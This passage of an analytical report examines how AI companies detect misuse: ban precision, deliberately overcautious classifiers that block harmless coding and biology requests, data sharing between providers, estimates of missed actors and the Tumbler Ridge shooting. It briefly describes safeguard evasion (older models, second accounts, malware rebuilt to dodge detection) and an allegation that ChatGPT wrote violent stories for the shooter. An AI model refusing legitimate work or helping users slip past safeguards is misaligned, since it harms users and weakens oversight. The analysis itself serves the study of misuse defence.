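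Only about 3 or 4 per cent of banned users appealed in most of these periods, and they aren't typical of everyone who was banned, so the last column can't be read as an error rate of fewer than four wrong bans in 1,000. Someone running thousands of throwaway accounts has little reason to appeal any of them. An innocent person who used the free version twice may not bother either, while a programmer whose work depends on the account almost certainly will.

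There were 42,000 wrongful bans in early 2026 if everyone wrongly banned appealed and won, but about 1.2 million if users who didn't appeal were innocent as often as appeals succeeded. Neither number is a firm limit, because reviewers can reject an innocent person's appeal or reinstate an offender, and some appeals concern bans from the previous period.

A more fundamental problem is that these figures mix different offences, which Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says range from repeated violations of the usage policy to opening an account from an unsupported location. A successful appeal by someone who proves that they live in Canada doesn't show how often the company mistakes scientists for people planning a poisoning. To measure that, Anthropic would need to have reviewers who had not seen the original decisions check a random sample of bans for each offence, including bans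 that nobody had appealed.

OpenAI's figures are harder to compare. Its *Trust & transparency* page reports 126,597 child-safety reports and 794 government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, but neither figure shows how many innocent users were caught. OpenAI also publishes moderation data for the European Union. According to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company may record several actions for one piece of content and counts warnings as suspensions of service, so a total of the suspensions would include users who kept their accounts.

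### Mistakes the companies have acknowledged

On 5 June 2026, OpenAI suspended some users by mistake. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) reproduces the company's status notice, which lists the incident as minor and lasting under three hours. OpenAI restored the accounts and emailed their owners, but the notice did not include the number of users affected.

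At least one person banned that day stayed banned. In the OpenAI forum thread *Account Deactivated*, rvarella denied breaking any rules and described receiving the ban email on 5 June, then an automated rejection of the appeal. A support employee confirmed that a fault had deactivated some accounts incorrectly, but after looking into the case said the decision stood, without giving a reason. OpenAI may have overlooked a ban caused by the fault, or rvarella may have been an offender who happened to be banned on the same day. In a table of appeals, the ban would count as correct either way.

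More complaints followed in November. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026) that several users had lost their accounts without warning, including some who paid $200 a month. One belonged to OpenAI's access programme for security work and used a physical security key, so passing the checks apparently didn't protect them. Another learned that OpenAI had linked their account to one it had closed earlier. This user denied having a second account and appealed, but was refused in about an hour.

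These complaints are weak evidence of how often OpenAI was wrong, because offenders complain too. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) found that many of the reports came from people who had resold API credit, shared subscriptions or turned the coding tool Codex into an unofficial API, though some users said they had done none of this. OpenAI had not commented on the bans when the article appeared.

The same article describes a clearer mistake, in which OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" after the researcher did some reverse engineering (taking software apart to see how it works). Eleven days later the company restored the account, apologised and said it had never prohibited reverse engineering. Given the arithmetic, we would expect the false alarms to include users like this researcher, whose work resembled an attacker's.

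### Safeguards that block innocent requests on purpose

Some false alarms are deliberate. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the classifiers to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless, so that a user who slipped slightly past a classifier would still reach only harmless material. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and says the company made it much larger than at any previous launch.

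A day after the launch, the journalist Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, collected users' complaints about refusals of harmless questions. Anthropic had warned that this would happen and said the safeguards would trigger in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average.

That figure includes sessions in which the safeguards triggered correctly, so it is not a false positive rate. But the two are nearly equal when malicious sessions are rare. If the safeguards triggered in 40 of every 1,000 sessions and one of the 1,000 was malicious, at least 39 of those 40 sessions were innocent. Many of them presumably involved ambiguous subjects that Anthropic meant to block, but asking about those subjects doesn't make a user malicious.

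Anthropic's next change increased false alarms. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone because it could not check users' nationality quickly enough. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the researchers' technique in over 99 per cent of cases but flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

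The new classifier may have added little safety. Anthropic had tested several weaker models, including some from other companies, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. An attacker blocked from using Fable 5 could have used one of those instead, while programmers with harmless requests lost some use of a model they were paying for. Without the classifier, though, Anthropic might not have been able to offer the model at all.

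In biology, Anthropic moved in the opposite direction. It reported that, in testing, its August 2026 update made Fable 5 hand about 85 per cent fewer biology questions to a weaker model. So the company was willing, two months later, to let Fable 5 answer most of the biology questions that the original classifier had diverted. The share of innocent questions among those diverted was probably even higher, since the new classifier still blocks professional research in virology and toxicology, most of which is presumably honest.

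### When nobody can say who the offender is

Everything so far assumes that somebody could eventually sort the flagged users into malicious and innocent. In biology this may be impossible even with the full conversation. One researcher outside the United States used thousands of messages over several weeks to plan experiments on how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic explains that such work could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early, or help somebody create one. The researcher was affiliated with a credible institution, but also hid behind American servers and an automatically generated email address.

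The classifiers blocked this work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used two older ones, which Anthropic says gave mainly clerical help. Reading more would not have settled what the researcher wanted the virus for. The purpose of the smallpox-family grant application that came through a reseller is also hard to determine, because it proposed to find genes that switch off part of the body's defences, and that knowledge is equally useful for weakening a virus and for strengthening one.

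Anthropic banned the scientists in its five biology cases, all of whom had got around its regional restrictions, but it doesn't claim that they meant harm. The precision of these bans depends on what counts as an offence. It is 100 per cent if the offence is evading the restrictions. Anthropic doesn't know whether any of the scientists wanted to build a weapon, so if that is the offence, the precision could be anything from zero to 100 per cent.

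Anthropic's 30-day search of activity linked to adversarial state institutions gives the closest thing to a published precision figure for this kind of work. Most of the roughly 35 research efforts it found were ordinary civilian science, and the company doesn't say how many had notable potential for misuse. If five did, 14 per cent of the efforts deserved a closer look, even in a search limited to institutions Anthropic already had reason to worry about, and the people behind those five might still have been innocent.

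Precision can depend on what the provider counts, even when a group's purpose is clear. Members of the Russian drone group trained software on footage of combat in Ukraine, used a point in Donetsk as their practice target, and designed drones that could choose a target, including a person, and detonate without human approval. But eight of the group's nine accounts contained only ordinary freelance work.

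Anthropic was right about the one group it found, but if each account is judged by what it contained, it was right about only one in nine, or 11 per cent. In its weapons cases Anthropic bans every account it can link to the actor. This makes sense if the same few people used all nine, because they could otherwise continue from another account. It would be much harder to defend if some of the other eight belonged to a colleague who built websites and knew nothing about the drones. Anthropic says only that the team mixed civilian and military work.

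The drone group also shows why an account's history is a poor guide to what its user will do later. The members opened their accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 but began the weapons project only in mid-May, so a reviewer would have been right to clear all nine before then.

### What each action costs

A precision of 1 per cent, or 99 innocent users for each offender, would be acceptable for choosing which accounts to review but far too low for arrests. Let *C* be the harm an action does to an innocent user, and *B* the harm it prevents when the user is malicious. The action is worth taking if it affects no more than *B* / *C* innocent users for each offender or, equivalently, if its precision is at least *C* / (*B* + *C*).

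The values in this table are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Action | Harm to an innocent user (C) | Harm prevented per offender (B) | Innocent users tolerable per offender | Minimum precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent review | 1 | 200 | 200 | 0.5% |
| Refusing one request | 5 | 100 | 20 | 5% |
| Ban | 200 | 600 | 3 | 25% |
| Police report | 8,000 | 4,000 | 0.5 | 67% |

With these values, the first detector's 111 innocent users per offender would justify only a silent review. After an independent second review there are 1.2 innocent users per offender, which is enough for a ban but not for a police report. If the two stages make the same mistakes, as in the example with the penetration testers, there are 4.8, and the provider should refuse requests but not ban anyone. A provider that wrongly assumed independence would therefore ban 390 innocent people after expecting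 to ban 100.

A silent review does little harm to an innocent user if nothing comes of it, though anyone who objects to the monitoring itself would consider the harm greater. Staff time limits the number of reviews more than this harm does. Quietly giving the user worse answers, by contrast, harms them without their knowledge. In a statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic explained that it hid its restriction on AI research because users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and have "very few false positives". Hiding the safeguard may therefore reduce the number of mistakes. But the people it affects can't appeal against something they don't know about, so the company would also have trouble discovering that it had been wrong. When Anthropic made the restriction visible, a spokesperson warned in Fortune that users might see more false positives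 while the company refined the classifiers.

The harm a refusal does depends on how often it happens to the same person. A student who gets one answer from a weaker model loses almost nothing, but a toxicologist who is refused all day can't use the product. The benefit, *B*, varies even more. If a single answer could help someone cause an epidemic, *B* might be 100,000 instead of 100, and the provider could justify refusing 20,000 innocent people to stop one offender. This is roughly Anthropic's reasoning for blocking almost all biology at first. The same formula counts against blocking anything the offender can easily get from another model, because *B* is then close to zero.

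Restricting a whole account disrupts a user's work more than refusing a single request, because it also affects everything else they do. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how the company moved users of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to an older model when its monitors flagged them as suspicious. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic, but users caught by mistake had to verify their identity to get the newer model back. In the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, one user accused OpenAI of locking people out with "false triggers". The company planned to switch to judging single requests in most cases, which should make each false alarm less disruptive even if there are just as many.

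A banned user can lose years of work. One user in the November complaints had kept notes and a diary in ChatGPT and could no longer open them. Providers can reduce this harm without catching fewer offenders. Anthropic lets banned consumers log in to export their data. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a temporary limit on API access while the company reviews an account. For a few days, such a limit stops an attacker nearly as well as a ban, and it is much easier to undo. Reducing the harm lowers *C*, which lets the provider act on weaker evidence and so act earlier.

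A police report is the hardest action to reverse. A provider can restore an account, but it can't undo a search of someone's home or make an employer forget about it, and it doesn't control what the police do with the report. A report can also do more good than a ban, since a banned offender can open an account elsewhere. Even so, most of the people a provider reports would need to be real offenders, unless the threatened harm were very great.

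Companies report many users for child-abuse material, but much of that reporting relies on evidence that is unavailable for new actors. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US clearinghouse for such cases in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from matching files against the fingerprints of known images, which seldom confuses an innocent picture with a listed one. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for previously unknown images. A previously unknown hacker or weapons developer has no fingerprint on any list, so a provider that wanted to report one would have to rely on the kind of judgement that flagged 111 innocent users for each offender, and then on a reviewer good enough to clear nearly all of the innocent users.

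## Does sharing between companies reveal new actors?

An investigator with a lead from another company has far fewer accounts to search than one who starts with ten million. Providers therefore exchange information about malicious users with each other and with social networks, security firms and governments. What the recipient can find depends on the information shared.

| What a company shares | Example | What it can match | Main weakness |
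|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | The domain of a fake news site | Anyone who uses the same domain | The actor can replace it cheaply |
| Behavioural signature | Requests for exactly 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts | The same actor on a new account | The recipient must be able to scan conversations |
| Description of a method | A way of passing off a break-in as a security audit | Anyone who uses the method, including newcomers | Honest security testers may look the same |
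| Tip about an actor | News that a banned propagandist has come back | The same actor on another service | An investigator has to follow it up |

An indicator can identify only an actor somebody has already found. Sharing could not have helped companies find the two cousins who defrauded pet owners, because nobody had anything to share until the newspaper wrote about them. But an actor known to one company may be unknown to all the others, and an indicator gives them a first lead. A description of a method can do more, since it may lead the recipient to a group that no company has come across.

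Indicators also go out of date. The Russian espionage group that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware. If one did, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. A fingerprint of the old file would not match the rebuilt one, but the habit of rebuilding files in this way might still reveal the group.

### A Kenyan campaign on two services

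OpenAI noticed that an actor it had dealt with before was active on its service again, and told Anthropic. Anthropic then looked for coordinated fake posting about Kenya and found one person using Claude to write political tweets in batches of exactly 50.

Claude turned the actor's talking points and hashtags into posts of the right length, sometimes formatted so the actor could copy the whole batch at once. Many posts praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The actor told Claude to make the posts look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people.

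Anthropic would have had trouble finding this account from the conversations alone. The same person used the same template, word for word, to advertise retail brands, so a rule that flagged the template would also have flagged the advertising, and probably the work of other marketing agencies. Anthropic doesn't disclose what OpenAI's tip contained, but the tip presumably included the country, which would have narrowed the search a great deal.

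The actor was new to Anthropic but not to OpenAI, so it was not strictly an unknown actor. The tip was still useful, because an actor who loses one account can open another with a competitor in minutes, and a ban disrupts the actor much more if the competitor hears about it. Anthropic doesn't say whether the actor moved to Claude after trouble at OpenAI or had used both services all along.

The tip probably prevented little harm, since Anthropic found no sign that the posts had reached real people. Anthropic never learned who the actor was.

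### A Chinese operator with several models

Sharing between AI companies would have achieved less in the case of the ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, this user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister soon afterwards. According to OpenAI, the plan had six parts, including sending Japanese politicians complaints from fake foreign residents and stirring up anger about American tariffs.

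ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report, which covered five of the six themes and named a hashtag the operation had launched. OpenAI searched for the hashtag and found it in posts from late October onwards on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv. Hardly anyone had seen the posts, and the most popular meme OpenAI found on Pixiv had 108 views.

The posts did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. In one monthly report the user claimed that teams in their province had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese models that anyone can download, though OpenAI could not confirm this. If the teams ran the models on their own machines, a tip to the developers would have been useless.

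The social networks were better placed to act because they could search for the hashtag and for accounts created in the same few days. According to the user, they removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. OpenAI doesn't say what prompted the removals.

An old indicator helped OpenAI identify a user whose prompts described a website that published personal information about dissidents. OpenAI had linked the website to Spamouflage in 2024, and Meta had traced Spamouflage to people in Chinese law enforcement in 2023. Indicators are best at connecting new accounts to known actors, as this one did.

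### What companies print and what they pass on privately

Anthropic now publishes many of its indicators. For the Malaysian election platform, it lists domains, hosting addresses, code repositories and fake accounts. For the French agency, it gives the identifier that ties the fake news sites to one operator and a sample of the sites, and says the full list is "available separately". Its account of the Kenyan campaign gives two hashtags and the actor's marketing names, but no similar list of indicators. In other cases, including those of the Russian state media desks and the Iranian propaganda offices, it also sent indicators to industry and research partners.

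Companies mostly keep behavioural signatures to themselves. Anthropic often mentions detections built around an actor's habits without describing the rules they use. This makes sense because actors can read threat reports too, and a propagandist who learns that asking for batches of 50 led to detection can ask for 47 instead. But this secrecy puts companies with no sharing partners at a disadvantage. A small AI firm may have to rely on published lists, which the actor can also read.

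### The channels and their results

The main channel between AI companies is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body launched in July 2023. All its members signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Six companies take part in the pilot, none of them Chinese: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

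The agreement is deliberately narrow. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* limits it to flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards), threats, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. "Threats" means attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Someone who attacks companies with a stolen API key seems to fit that definition, but someone who opens an ordinary account and asks for 50 tweets does not. OpenAI may therefore have shared its tip about Kenya through another channel, though Anthropic doesn't name one.

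The Frontier Model Forum has published no figures for how much its members share. Its *Progress Update*, from February 2026, mentions collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, which the Forum published that May, says that sharing has led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms. Neither document counts the actors that a member found because of another member's information, so the public can't tell whether there have been any. The Forum plans to try sharing with other leading AI companies and is exploring what it could share with governments.

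These rivals have an obvious commercial reason to cooperate against covert copying of their models. A blog post, *Frontier Model Forum*, relays a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to share signs of such copying through the Forum. Sharing could work well because a proxy address that one provider blocks may be in use at another.

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), published a playbook for companies that want to share information about AI-related cyber threats voluntarily. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan then called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre, through which companies would warn each other and the government. In February 2026 a CISA official told reporters that there was no timeline for the centre and that a draft memo was still circulating among agencies, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The official described the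 latest step as an "ongoing policy dialogue", according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). A separate organisation with the same name had already launched at the Kennedy Space Center, according to EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025).

A federal clearinghouse called Gold Eagle started faster. CyberScoop reported that by its public launch in 2026, it was already receiving reports of software flaws and deciding which to patch first. Patching a flaw stops unknown hackers as well as known ones, though it doesn't identify any of them.

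Others want more sharing. CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, argues that AI companies and the government need to share information because Anthropic's own monitoring detected the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues for an AI threat fusion centre. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group associated with the chipmaker Nvidia, announced plans for an exchange called SAFE (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

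Security firms have shared threat information for longer and on a larger scale. Brown (2026) writes in *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More* that Trinity Cyber alone gives the Cyber Threat Alliance several thousand indicators a week. The company also receives other members' research before publication. Many indicators don't necessarily mean many actors, though, since one gang can own hundreds of domains.

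### A common language for misuse

Companies can compare cases of misuse more easily if they describe them in the same way. To describe hacking, many use MITRE ATT&CK, which gives each technique an ID number. All 13,873 actions that Guru and colleagues recorded fitted an existing category. But the feature that made GTG-1002 so dangerous, an AI agent that linked the stages of an attack and changed course by itself, had no ID number. A company that received only the group's list of 30 techniques could have mistaken the group for one of the dozens of medium-risk actors with similar lists.

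Anthropic and MITRE are discussing additions to MITRE's catalogue of attack methods. Microsoft proposed some in 2024, including the use of a language model for reconnaissance. MITRE also keeps a second catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems. New entries would help companies describe methods to each other, which is the kind of sharing most likely to expose new actors. But an entry as broad as "uses a model for reconnaissance" would match a huge number of honest users.

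Prompts need a more precise format. In 2025, the security researcher Thomas Roccia released NOVA, a tool that lets people write and exchange rules for recognising malicious prompts. A rule can look for particular words, similar meanings, or anything that a language model classifies as fitting a description. A rule that looks for the exact wording of the Bangladeshi operator's script would rarely flag anyone else, but would fail as soon as the operator rewrote the script. A rule that looks for requests for batches of political headlines would still work after the rewrite, but would also flag newsrooms.

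The Frontier Model Forum has proposed a common severity scale for jailbreaks, modelled on the one security firms use for software flaws. It grades a jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). The scale should help a company decide which of a competitor's warnings to deal with first, but it was not designed to show who is using the jailbreak.

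### Why companies hold back

Sharing prompts may expose private information about the user or someone else, unlike sharing a fake news site's domain, which is already public. For example, if Anthropic had shared the conversations from the MEK-linked operation as evidence, it would have further spread the operation's psychological profiles of people in Iran. Companies can often avoid this by sharing only account names or a description of the method, but the recipient then has less evidence to check.

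In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes some of the legal risk of sharing. It lets companies share threat information with the government and each other (Congressional Research Service, *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, 2026). It also limits participants' liability and exempts what they share from freedom-of-information requests (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*).

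Congress has kept these protections in force through temporary extensions. The current extension expires on 11 December 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). A long-term renewal has stalled because Senator Rand Paul insists on adding a provision about speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Even a renewed law might not help much with propaganda or weapons research, since it protects the sharing of cyber threat indicators.

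Competition law is another worry, because six rivals that discuss which customers to refuse could look like a cartel. The Forum had to design its agreement around that risk. A former government council gave companies legal cover for such discussions, but its replacement does not, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

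Sharing can also expose a company's secrets. Explaining how it found an actor reveals something about its detection system, and telling a competitor about a jailbreak may mean admitting that the jailbreak worked on its own model. The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing loses its value quickly if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. It also warns against sharing too much, because recipients then have to sort through reports without context.

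The leads that could reveal a new actor are probably the hardest to share. An actor who splits work between two companies may look only mildly suspicious to each, just as an actor who splits it between two unlinked accounts can at a single company. To connect the activity, the companies would have to exchange information about large numbers of customers whom neither has good reason to suspect, most of them innocent.

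### When a mistake travels

Suppose a company shares a list of 100 banned users, 20 of whom are innocent. The list is an excellent source of leads, because four in five people on it are offenders, compared with one in a hundred of those flagged by the detector in the earlier example. But if five other companies ban everyone on the list without checking, the 20 innocent people lose access to six services instead of one. Anyone who wins an appeal at the first company may still have to appeal to the other five, unless the first company also shares its corrections.

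Sharing can also make a mistake look confirmed. If company B bans a user because of a mistaken tip from company A and reports the ban, A may conclude that B has independent evidence. Both companies are then certain, although only A examined the user's behaviour. Each company can guard against this by recording where a lead came from and finding its own evidence before it acts. Anthropic did its own investigation after the tip about Kenya and after INPACT's tip about the radio station in Bangui.

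Some indicators are easy to misuse without an explanation. Anthropic published a list of hashtags that S2T's surveillance software had tracked and noted that "they are not indicators of the actor". Someone who missed the note might have mistaken the people under surveillance for the people running it.

An actor could also plant false information. The Chinese user in OpenAI's case described provoking a dissident, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then filing thousands of complaints about the replies. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had sent the complaints, but X had restricted the dissident's account by late November 2025. The user also quoted an official who said that operators had forged American county court documents to get a social network to remove content. If AI companies acted automatically on each other's warnings, one convincing forgery could cut a dissident off from several models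 at once.

### Estimating how many actors everyone missed

Two companies that compare their lists of known malicious actors can estimate how many actors both have missed, which neither could do alone. Biologists use the same method to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many fish in the next catch have marks.

Suppose company A finds 60 malicious actors in a year, company B finds 50, and 15 are on both lists. A has therefore found 15 of B's 50, or 30 per cent. If B's list is a fair sample of all the actors, A has found 30 per cent of the total, so the total is 60 / 0.3 = 200. As a formula:

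total = (A's finds × B's finds) / finds in common = (60 × 50) / 15 = 200

Together, the companies have found 60 + 50 − 15 = 95 actors, which leaves an estimated 105 unseen. This estimate is rough because the companies have only 15 finds in common. Chance alone could put the true total anywhere between about 150 and 280.

The estimate also assumes that an actor whom A catches is no more likely than any other to be caught by B. This is probably false, because an actor who gets careless with one company will usually be careless with the other. Here is what could happen if there were really 400 actors:

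| | Careless actors | Careful actors | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| A finds | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| B finds | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Both find, on average | 13.5 | 1 | about 15 |

The companies would see the same three numbers as before and estimate 200 again, but 305 actors would be unseen, not 105. In the extreme case, where neither company ever catches a careful actor, the estimate counts only the careless ones and stays at 200 however many careful actors there are.

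Other errors push the estimate up. Suppose there are 300 actors, of whom 100 use only A's model, 100 use only B's and 100 use both. If A catches 30 per cent of its users and B catches 25 per cent, they again find 60 and 50, but on average only 7.5 are in common, so the formula gives 400. The companies could also miss that two of their cases involve the same actor, which is easy to do when each makes up its own names for actors. If they recognised only ten of the 15 matches in the earlier example, the estimate would rise from 200 to 300.

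Tips also distort the result. If B found five of the 15 shared actors only because A had told it about them, those five aren't evidence of B's own ability to find people. Without them, B has found 45 actors, ten of whom A also found, and the estimate becomes 60 × 45 / 10 = 270. Any such calculation for OpenAI and Anthropic would have to exclude the Kenyan actor.

A list from a third company, C, would help to test for the problem of careless actors. Suppose A caught half of the actors that both B and C caught, but only a tenth of those that C caught and B missed. That would suggest that A and B tend to catch the same sort of actor, and that their estimate is too low. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum could try this. But adding more lists can't reveal an actor careful enough to evade every company.

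To estimate how many previously unknown actors they miss, the companies would have to exclude actors whom someone was already tracking. They would also need their full lists, because they publish only a selection of their cases. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published the three numbers the formula requires, although they could publish them without naming any users.

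## What can a company do with a warning before anyone is hurt?

Estimates like these count an actor as found once a company has noticed it, whatever the company does next. In June 2025, OpenAI closed the account of a ChatGPT user in British Columbia, Canada, after the user's conversations raised an alarm about gun violence, but the same person killed eight people eight months later.

### From watching to calling the police

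A company with a warning has roughly seven options, and the more drastic ones generally need better evidence.

| Action | Evidence it needs | What it can stop | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | A reason to look | Nothing by itself, though it may reveal targets and accomplices | The actor keeps working |
| Refuse | One harmful request | The step the user asked for | Rewording, other models, work by hand |
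| Restrict | Several suspicious requests | A fast attack, while staff investigate | Whatever the account can still do |
| Ban | A clear breach of the rules | Work that needs this model | New accounts, finished tools, plans that need no model |
| Warn likely victims | A target the company can identify | Harm the target can block, such as the use of a stolen password | Targets nobody can reach |
| Tell other companies | A finding they can check | A move to another service | Models on private machines |
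| Tell the police | A credible threat from someone the police can find | Violence that needs no computer | Threats the police can't confirm or have no power to act on |

The order is only approximate. A warning to a victim may need less evidence than a ban, because a company can tell a hospital that its passwords have leaked without accusing anyone.

Watching an actor is easiest to justify while they are still planning. The fastest hackers in Anthropic's reports finished in about three hours, so if a company had watched them for a day to learn more, the attack would have been over before it acted.

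Warnings can stop some harm that a ban can't. An Anthropic report describes a ShinyHunters affiliate who took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. Banning the affiliate from Claude would not have protected those organisations, because stolen tokens keep working until they expire or somebody cancels them. A prompt warning would have let the organisations cancel them. The report also describes a Russian espionage group that linked its own devices to victims' WhatsApp accounts and suppressed read receipts so that the owners wouldn't notice. An owner who received a warning could remove the extra device in a minute.

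Fraud victims are harder to warn. Reuters reported that OpenAI had banned a group that used ChatGPT to run a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men and had probably defrauded hundreds of people a month (Sophia, 2026). An AI company may see the scammers' scripts without learning how to reach the people who receive them. Scammers using other accounts in the same disclosure posed as law firms and American police to target people who had already lost money to fraud. A real warning from an unfamiliar company would look much like one of their messages, so the victim's bank is probably better placed to send it.

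### The Tumbler Ridge case

OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February 2026 (O'Leary, 2026). According to the letter, an automated system detected the user's account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not identify the "credible and imminent planning" that its threshold for telling the police required.

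About a dozen employees reviewed the account, and some recommended telling the police, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026). The company's leaders overruled them.

On 10 February 2026 the 18-year-old user killed their mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, before dying by suicide. The B.C. government (2026) counts 27 people wounded. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reported that OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting. Once the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the shooter had got around the ban with a second ChatGPT account. Its system for recognising banned users who return had not detected the shooter.

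O'Leary writes in the letter that OpenAI has since made its criteria for reporting users to the police more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing an attack's target, means and timing in a chat. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would report the account it banned in June 2025.

According to the letter, the work on the criteria took place "several months ago", which suggests that at least some of the changes came before the shooting. If so, OpenAI could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had recently banned, and might have reported this one in time. The letter doesn't mention such a review. Whenever a company lowers its threshold, rechecking the cases that fell just short of the old one would be a fairly easy precaution.

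OpenAI also promised the Canadian government a direct point of contact for the police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of its automated thresholds. In April Altman apologised to the town. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026).

That month, the families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in California. Thirty people who had been at the school, including students and teachers, filed their own complaints on 2 September. Their complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the user a credible threat to real people and that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, NPR). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely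 false" that the head of that team had taken part in the decision, and denied that public relations had influenced it.

British Columbia filed its own lawsuit on 21 September. It wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The Canadian lawyer who writes as kylaleelawyer thinks the province's legal theory is new and faces real obstacles (*British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*).

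Outsiders can't easily judge whether the reviewers' decision was reasonable given what they saw. The province's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to share the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). A 90-page complaint now describes some of the conversations and alleges that ChatGPT wrote violent stories for the shooter (Global News, *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter*). If the reviewers saw mainly stories, their decision was harder than it looks in hindsight, because novelists ask for violent stories too, but it is much harder to excuse if they saw a plan.

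### Should companies report more people?

Eby wants a national threshold for when AI companies must alert the authorities, so that each company doesn't set its own. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people who look at the safety systems are "the same people who make money from it". Marple sees Tumbler Ridge as an example of the risk of letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats.

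Another argument for reporting more cases is that an AI company is badly placed to decide alone whether a threat is credible. The company sees what a user types, while the police may know about earlier visits to the house or guns in it. A conversation that looks ambiguous to the company could look urgent to an officer who knows this. The police had dealt with the B.C. shooter before, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI sued over failure to report threat before deadly B.C. shooting* (2026).

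The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal group, opposes a federal bill that deals with such reports. The group's *The Safe Social Media Act* (2026) argues that a company can't find every dangerous conversation without scanning all of them, that people will avoid sensitive topics if their chats might reach the police, and that the police could obtain private messages without the judge's permission they would otherwise need.

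The objection to scanning applies to any detection, and OpenAI already scans conversations whether or not it reports anyone. The other two objections do get stronger as the threshold for reporting falls. If a lower threshold leads people with violent thoughts to stop confiding in chatbots, companies could eventually detect fewer dangerous people.

False reports can also do direct harm, for example when armed officers arrive at the home of someone who was writing a thriller. Whether the risk is worth taking depends partly on how often a report would prevent an attack. British Columbia asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). It could have, but only if several later steps had also succeeded. As an invented example, suppose the police have a 60 per cent chance of following up a report and then a 50 per cent chance of removing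 any guns or getting the person treatment, and the effect has a 50 per cent chance of lasting eight months. The report would then have a 15 per cent chance of preventing the attack.

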